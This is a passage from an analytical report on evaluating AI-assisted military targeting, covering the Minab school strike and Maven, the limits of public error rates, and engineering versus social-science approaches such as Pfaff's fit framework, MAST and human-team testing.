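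The calculation can still help a planner decide how many people a campaign needs. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day takes 500 hours of work, so at least 21 teams have to be on duty around the clock, or 42 teams in total with 12-hour shifts. Extra teams do not help if one commander has to approve every target, because that commander would still have only 86 seconds for each.

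Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). More time for review would solve only part of the problem, because a reviewer with an hour will still approve a strike on the wrong building if the only record she can see lists it as a barracks.

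### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

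The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. An official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. Satellite images later showed a playground and separate entrances, and the school had its own website. American intelligence staff had still left the site listed as a military facility in their targeting database.

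One analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been moving from an older database, MIDB, to a newer one, MARS, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the transition as delayed.

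In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that sources blamed people, pointing to outdated data that staff had maintained and fed into Maven. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

These accounts are compatible, because the March sources were responding to suspicions that AI had malfunctioned or picked the school, while the September report concerned what people expected of the software. According to Hindustan Times' summary of that report, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. That would be an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the aircraft-identification experiments did not test. Officials also told Bloomberg that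 the order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who work to protect civilians.

Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if the company is right about its contract, the software could still have misled its users. If staff believed that Maven checked the age of intelligence, but Palantir had never promised such a check, then nobody was checking it.

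Three of CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and other staff, working in a different one, expected warnings from Maven.

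The two failures call for different remedies. If no warning reached the people who approved the target, a developer could add one. A source told Bloomberg that, after the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If staff had ignored several warnings, they might ignore another, so the software could instead block approval until someone has confirmed what the site is now used for. To test either remedy, an evaluator could mix records known to be out of date with current ones, then count how many the software flags and how many of those the staff investigate.

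A more serious claim, that Maven recommended the school site as a target, has much weaker support. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this claim to Bloomberg, but the summaries of Bloomberg's investigation in Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express do not mention it. The New Indian Express also notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision, but he was giving his opinion rather than reporting a finding from the investigation.

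| Claim | Public evidence | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Preliminary US assessment, officials' accounts, outside investigations | Well supported, though the US has not formally accepted blame |
| The targeting database listed the site as military | Several outlets' sources and satellite images | Well supported |
| Central Command used Maven in the campaign | Officials' statements | Established |
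| Staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg | Reported, with no published document |
| Staff ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three anonymous sources, through CNN | Reported, with no published document |
| Maven or Claude proposed or ranked the school | One second-hand claim | Not established |
| A person checked the site's current use before the strike | No official answer to lawmakers who asked | Unknown |

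It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff picked the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An outdated record can therefore lead to such a strike without a learned model. At Minab, AI might have made the error more likely by increasing the number of targets or giving staff false confidence in the data. To tell whether it did, investigators would need to know how staff would have reviewed the same record without Maven.

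The full investigation might answer some of these questions. Central Command received its findings in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although it had been almost complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. As of early November, the report did not appear to have been made public.

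### Why these cases seldom yield an error rate

To calculate an error rate, an evaluator needs the number of errors and the number of times an error could have occurred. Armed forces usually classify both. If outsiders learn of 13 mistaken strikes among 13,000, for example, the apparent rate is 0.1 per cent. If those 13 are only a tenth of the mistakes, the true rate is 1 per cent.

Even the true rate of mistaken strikes would not measure the software's error rate, because staff screen its proposals first. In a hypothetical campaign, the software proposes 20,000 targets, of which 1,000 are wrong. Staff reject 870 of the wrong ones, and commanders strike 13,000 targets, including the other 130 wrong ones. One per cent of the strikes are mistaken, but 5 per cent of the software's proposals were wrong and staff caught 87 per cent of those. A list of strikes would not show either of the last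 two figures or the targets that the software failed to find.

Evaluators also lack a comparison group. To learn whether AI makes strikes more or less accurate, they would need similar strikes that staff planned without it. Commanders do not assign targets to the two methods at random, and an earlier war is a poor comparison because its enemy, weapons and rules were different. Total harm also depends on the number of strikes, as the earlier oversight calculation showed, and Semafor raises the same concern about automation in general.

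Public reports are also a biased sample of what happens. The dead in the best-known cases were airline passengers, allied airmen and schoolchildren, whose governments or families demanded answers. A mistaken strike on an empty shed may never reach a journalist, and when an officer rejects a bad target in time, there is no strike to investigate. Companies and armed forces also have reasons to publicise successes. Nobody can tell from the published cases which of these biases is larger.

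Operators' estimates are useful but hard to interpret. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He has seen the problem at the front, but his estimate includes no target count and no explanation of how he knows about the targets his drones missed.

### The records an investigator would need

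Fogarty could correct the Vincennes crew's memories because Aegis had recorded the airliner's altitude. An investigation of a system such as Maven would need records of the data, the software and the people who used it:

- The source record for each target, with the dates of its images and the last time anyone verified it.
- Notes about the same site in other databases, including those that had no connection to the targeting system.
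- The version and settings of each AI component, including its alert threshold and any instructions to a language model.
- Each component's inputs and outputs, with confidence scores and rankings.
- Every warning the software raised, who saw it and what they did about it.
- What each operator had on screen, and when she opened, changed, approved or rejected a target.
- Messages and orders about the target, including deadlines and the number of other targets waiting.
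- The later damage assessment, and what investigators eventually found at the site.

For Minab, the record of warnings would help show whether CNN's sources or Bloomberg's described the main failure. The component outputs would show whether Maven proposed the school, raised its rank or merely displayed a target that someone chose years before. The screen records would show whether whoever approved the target could have seen the playground.

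Investigators should keep the same records for targets that staff rejected or never struck, because calculating an error rate requires them. They could then draw 300 targets at random from the whole log and have independent analysts check each one against recent images. If the analysts found no outdated records, the rate of such records in the log would probably be below 1 per cent. An armed force could publish that result without revealing any target's location.

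## How engineering and social-science evaluations differ

An engineer and a social scientist could study the same complete log of a targeting system and still disagree about whether an army should keep using it. More data can resolve the disagreement if they used the log to answer different questions, but not if they disagree about which harms matter most or who has the right to accept a risk.

### One tool, two evaluators

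A hypothetical tool ranks possible targets for a division. Each day it scores several hundred entries from drone images, radio intercepts and older intelligence files, and lists the top 50. A targeting cell checks the list and takes it to the commander. The contract requires at least 45 of the 50 entries to be valid, meaning that the site matches its description and still has a military use.

| | Engineering evaluator | Social scientist |
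|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The tool and its components | The cell, its commander and the tool in daily use |
| Question | Does the list meet the requirement under the stated conditions? | How does the list change what people notice, question and approve? |
| Evidence | Labelled test cases, repeated runs, error counts | Observation, interviews, records of which entries staff opened |
| Standard of success | A pass mark set before the test | Staff have the time, knowledge and standing to reject a bad entry, and do so |
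| Treatment of context | Fixes the conditions so that others can repeat the test | Studies shifts, ranks and deadlines as causes of what happens |
| What counts as failure | Fewer than 45 valid entries | Approval has become a formality, even if most entries are valid |

Real evaluators often mix the two. A human-factors engineer who times officers as they check alerts is working in both columns.

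### When the verdicts conflict

In March the tool passes its test with 47 of 50 entries valid. The cell checks every entry against recent images and catches two-thirds of the errors, so on average one wrong target a day reaches the commander.

By September the developer has improved the tool, and 48 of the 50 entries are valid. The staff see so few errors that they open the images for only ten entries a day. They still catch two-thirds of the errors among those ten, but this is only about one error every four days, so about 1.7 wrong targets a day reach the commander.

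The engineer reports that the tool's score has risen from 94 to 96 per cent. The social scientist reports that analysts leave four-fifths of the entries unchecked and that the newest analyst has never seen a colleague reject one. Both reports are accurate, but a commander who read only the engineer's would think her risk had fallen by a third, when it had risen by about 70 per cent.

The social scientist could also correctly find that checking had stopped but wrongly infer that more mistakes were getting through. If the developer cut the tool's errors to one every two days, wrong targets would reach the commander at half the March rate even if nobody opened an image.

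The evaluators can settle this part of their dispute by counting the errors that reach the commander. To do so, they need the engineer's ground truth and a cell that is working as it normally does.

### Pfaff's case for judging fit

In *Fighting with Data*, Anthony Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a sound basis for trusting some AI components but not others. Pfaff, a philosopher and retired colonel who directs a research department at the US Army War College, spent four years observing the 18th Airborne Corps' experiments with AI targeting.

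If a classifier labels a vehicle a tank, an operator can check the sensor data, and the developer can retrain the model if the label is wrong. The classifier's record of right and wrong answers is therefore a good basis for deciding whether to trust it. When a model produces a plan or a forecast of enemy intent, the operator has nothing to check it against in advance, and the outcome is weak evidence afterwards, as the river-crossing example showed. Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have right answers that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as what an enemy commander intends, which remain uncertain however much data arrives.

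Pfaff criticizes computational reliabilism, the view that certain indicators justify believing a system's output. The indicators are checks on the model's correctness, its robustness, its record of success and failure, and expert judgement of its assumptions. Pfaff objects that past performance offers little assurance in a novel situation and that an output can be true without being useful.

People facing a mystery often reason by abduction, which means adopting the most plausible explanation and testing it. In Pfaff's example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles that stand too far apart for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They look for radio emissions and supply vehicles that would support either idea, and revise their view as reports come in. Nobody can mark the first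 guess right or wrong at the time, but an evaluator can still ask whether the software helped the staff notice the oddity, think of sensible explanations and change their minds.

Those questions correspond to the three kinds of fit that Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a shorter commentary, would have commanders assess. The monograph lists 13 metrics for them. Here is one of each kind, applied to the ranking tool:

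| Kind of fit | What it covers | One of Pfaff's metrics | A question for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system presents relevant information accurately and intelligibly | Uncertainty representation | Can staff see that the latest image of a site is seven years old? |
| Inferential | Whether people and software produce plausible, coherent explanations that help them decide | Plausibility | Does the reason for a high rank explain the evidence better than rival accounts do? |
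| Adaptive | Whether decisions are sound and timely, and improve with feedback | Feedback responsiveness | When staff report that a depot has closed, do related rankings change too? |

Pfaff separates the two groups of tools too sharply. Evaluators can also score forecasts if they have enough comparable cases. The ranking tool belongs in both groups because its rankings depend on a puzzle (whether a site is still a barracks) and on something closer to a mystery (whether striking it today would help the division).

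Classifiers also need a test of fit. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. That applies at least as much to a vehicle detector as to a planning tool, so it counts against Pfaff's view that reliability is enough for classifiers. Their claim is too general, though, as the earlier oversight arithmetic showed.

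### Fit without a pass mark

An engineer could fairly object that no tool can fail on fit. Pfaff writes that the metrics "could include" those on his list and sets no thresholds for them. He would use the commander's own threshold to decide whether an explanation is good enough to act on, and he concedes that this may be subjective. Two commanders could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same tool, and a supplier could blame any bad result on a change in the environment.

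Scores also depend on who gives them. Pfaff proposes that operators rate how well an explanation accounts for the evidence. The September staff might rate the tool highly because its list is easy to read, even though they no longer compare it with anything.

The problem is worst for "cognitive resonance", which Pfaff takes from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz. It measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. If a commander is convinced that the enemy will attack from the north, a tool that always predicts a northern attack will score close to 1, while one that warns her about the south will score badly just when she most needs the warning. Pfaff acknowledges that people who trust output because it matches their experience can reinforce their own biases, so resonance is an odd choice for a design standard.

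He also calls output that enabled good decisions clear evidence of good fit, and says that nobody can fully assess a decision until someone has carried it out. Assessing fit this way means judging plans by how they turned out, which is the problem that led him to look beyond reliability.

The best reply is that fit needs a local pass mark rather than a universal one. Engineers are in the same position, since no military standard specifies how many launchers a detector must find. Pfaff asks only for a good enough fit, which he defines as better than any competitor's, and he wants staffs to rescore every metric in each decision cycle. A commander could treat a falling score as a warning even if nobody had agreed on an acceptable score. A rising score would be harder to interpret, because the scorers may have grown used to the tool. The staff could guard against this by rescoring a few unchanged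 cases each time.

A programme could go further than Pfaff does and turn some of his metrics into pass-or-fail tests. Suppose an evaluator runs an exercise in which a bridge collapses at noon, and 12 of the tool's 50 rankings had assumed that the bridge was standing. The programme has decided beforehand that the cell and the tool together must correct at least ten of those 12 within 30 minutes. One cell corrects 11 and passes. Another cell, using the same tool, corrects only four and fails because its staff never look below the top of the list. Some of Pfaff's own suggestions are already close to this, such as F1 scores for detecting anomalies and statistical checks for inputs unlike the training data.

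Plausibility is harder to turn into a test. An evaluator could ask independent planners to score explanations without telling them which staffs had used the tool. But the planners who graded briefs for MA-Bench often disagreed with each other, even with a written checklist. The reply therefore works better for representation and adaptation than for inference.

Where operator fit does work, it begins to look like the reliability of the staff and the tool as a single unit. This view departs less from engineering than the title of Pfaff's commentary suggests, and it agrees with his description of the framework as a complement to existing methods.

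### A scorecard from intelligence writing

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is an earlier attempt to bring professional judgement into a scored evaluation. American intelligence analysts' reports must meet nine standards, which include naming sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. In 2019 a group from government and industry turned the standards into questions about AI systems. An evaluator scores each answer from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), giving a total between 9 and 36.

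The MAST questions cover sourcing, uncertainty, the distinction between data and conclusions, alternatives, relevance to the user, logic, consistency, accuracy and visual presentation. Because the total is a sum of the marks, a system with the lowest mark for accuracy and the highest for everything else would score 33 out of 36. A programme that used MAST to approve a targeting tool would need a separate minimum for accuracy.

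Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people place more trust in systems with higher MAST scores. They built high-MAST and low-MAST versions of two systems and randomly assigned each of 177 professionals to one version.

The 152 airport security officers used Facewise, which judges whether two photographs show the same person. They gave their own answer before seeing the software's. The high-MAST version added a confidence score, warnings about expired documents and details of the training data. The 25 intelligence analysts used READIT, which summarises and groups documents. The analysts had about an hour to uncover a terrorist plot in an invented city and write a 250-word report, which four researchers compared with the known answer. After exclusions and dropouts, 146 officers and 23 analysts remained.

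| Average result | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% right | 75% right | 2.82 (report score) | 3.33 (report score) |

Trust was higher with the high-MAST version in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only for Facewise on the first questionnaire. Neither difference in performance was statistically significant. Officers using the high-MAST version of Facewise took about two seconds longer over each pair of photographs.

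Individual MAST and trust ratings were much more closely related. Differences in MAST scores accounted for 31 to 37 per cent of the variation in trust among the officers and about 60 per cent among the analysts. But the same people completed all the questionnaires straight after the task, so anyone who liked the system may have rated it higher on everything. Each MAST question also came with a description of the relevant features, which could have raised the high-MAST scores whether or not participants had used those features.

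Salehi and colleagues conclude that MAST can help designers build systems that people trust, but warn that higher scores may not improve joint performance. The warning matters more for human oversight than the conclusion does. The researchers did not measure whether people's trust matched the software's reliability, so the added trust could have been deserved or misplaced.

The Facewise scores give some reason for concern. The software was right on about 60 per cent of the difficult pairs and more than 95 per cent of the easy ones. With 40 pairs of each kind, it would have scored about 78 per cent on its own. The officers, whose job included catching its errors, scored 77 and 75 per cent. The experiment had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show whether the software helped the officers, but there is no sign that their checking improved on the software's own result.

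MAST is still useful as a list of features to build. A target list that deserved a 4 for sourcing would let an officer see where each entry came from, but an evaluator would still have to find out whether the officer checked the sources.

### Revising the engineering process

In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, proposes changing how engineers write requirements, define quality and test. She begins with the "latent functionality gap", which arises when engineers assume that a system can do more than it can. A person then has to step in unexpectedly, perhaps without the time or information to do so.

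Cummings's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and the car could not detect that the driver was distracted. Neither function had seemed an important requirement. Cummings lists 14 considerations for avoiding such gaps, including where the AI is likely to fail, what new work this creates for people, and how time pressure affects them. For the ranking tool, an engineer would have to write down who checks an entry based on an old image and how long they have to do it.

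Engineers call qualities such as usability and maintainability "ilities". Cummings adds two more. Auditability is the ability to examine a system's data and models for bias and drift, and passive vulnerability is the system's susceptibility to being fooled by small changes in its environment. As an example of drift, she imagines a system with old training data that labels a school as a weapons facility. She wrote this three years before the Minab strike, though the known fault there was an outdated database record, not a model's label.

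The engineer's own evidence should also be auditable. Cummings cites a study that found that an average of 3.4 per cent of the items in ten major datasets were mislabelled. On a test set with that error rate, a perfect classifier would score only 96.6 per cent. The ground truth in an engineering test comes from people who were perhaps tired or hurried when they labelled the data, and social scientists know how to study such people.

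Cummings considers the usual sequence of developmental and then operational testing unsustainable for software that changes constantly. She wants further tests, including some with people, after every meaningful change, but leaves open what counts as meaningful. Her paper is a research agenda, and most of its points on testing are questions engineers have yet to answer.

### Testing people and software together

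Cognitive systems engineering treats people and machines as one system that does mental work. In *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues (2026) draw on this field and on research into how experienced people make decisions in real settings. They weigh the benefits and drawbacks of 11 study-design choices and argue that evaluations should be integrated, naturalistic, grounded and pattern-centred.

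These aims can conflict with the engineer's. A naturalistic test of the ranking tool would keep the interruptions, the shift change and the impatient commander, all of which make a result harder to repeat. An evaluator looking for patterns might learn more from three cells that each missed the same stale record than from an average score across 50 cells. The review offers a way to think through such choices but does not measure which choice best predicts accidents.

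ARLIS, an intelligence and security laboratory at the University of Maryland, proposed a simpler set of questions after a workshop in January 2021. Its *Should you Rely on That AI?* recommends finding out whether a tool is useful, whether it is usable and whether people use it appropriately. On these questions, the ranking tool in September would have passed on usefulness, probably passed on usability and failed on appropriate use.

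The most direct proposals for military testing come from an expert session at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where Helmer and colleagues argued that "system" should include the human users. They noted that many programmes assume a person will fix the machine's errors, but that testers rarely check this assumption and often ignore the chance that a person will overrule a correct output.

To show what this could change, Helmer and colleagues imagine that a system with 95 per cent reliability does worse in use than one with 90 per cent. Here are some invented rates that would produce that result:

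| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that the operator corrects | 10% | 70% |
| Right outputs that the operator overrules | 2% | 1% |
| Final decisions that are right | 93.6% | 96.1% |

A buyer who compared only the first row would choose the worse team, but filling in the other rows is slow. A tester can run a model on thousands of cases, whereas a human trial may have only tens of participants. Helmer and colleagues say there is no validated way yet to simulate the users, and they recommend starting human trials earlier in development. Michael Boardman of Britain's defence laboratory added that testers must repeat the work, possibly in the theatre of war, whenever the use or the environment changes.

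Participants in the session also disagreed about what human-centred testing means. More than half agreed that it means trying systems with operators in the intended setting, but more rejected than accepted the statement that it involves measuring human performance. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, so many may have objected to the idea of grading soldiers. However, a tester can't fill in the table without some measure of what the operators do.

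### Values and the authority to accept risk

Better methods would resolve the dispute over how many errors reached the commander in September, but even perfect data would not resolve every dispute. The two evaluators could agree that a stricter alert threshold would spare one farmhouse a month but let three more launchers fire on friendly troops, and still choose different thresholds.

The engineer's pass mark already contains a judgement of this kind, because the contract requires 45 valid entries out of 50 and so accepts up to five wrong ones on every list. The social scientist's standard does too, because she may value an officer's ability to refuse a target for its own sake, even where refusals do not reduce errors. The law settles part of this. If people must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, as the International Committee of the Red Cross says, then a list that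 nobody reads is unacceptable however accurate it is.

People who share the same values can still disagree about who should decide. Under the American safety standard, a designated authority accepts the remaining risk. Pfaff leaves the threshold for action to the commander. In his January strategy, Hegseth decided for the whole department that the risk of delay outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment. Neither the lieutenant who approves the entries nor the people who live beside the targets have a say in any of these arrangements.

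The choice of evaluator can also become a dispute over authority. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who took part in the Seoul session, warned that governments may argue more about who wrote a testing standard than about its content. He expected the interest group that wins within an armed force to shape the practices that survive. An acquisition office under pressure to deliver might prefer the engineer's 96 per cent figure, while a command that has to answer for mistaken strikes might want the number of uncaught errors.

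Responsibility for a mistake is even harder to assign. Armies hold commanders responsible for what they should have known. Pfaff argues that this standard could discourage commanders from using systems they can't fully understand, but that holding them responsible only for what they can know could let people blame an opaque model for human failures. In the September case, the commander had a report that the tool was 96 per cent accurate, while the tool's log showed that her staff had opened ten of 50 entries. If she could have read that log, the model's opacity would not excuse her. But if the programme had never given her access, the official who accepted the risk on her behalf would have more to explain.
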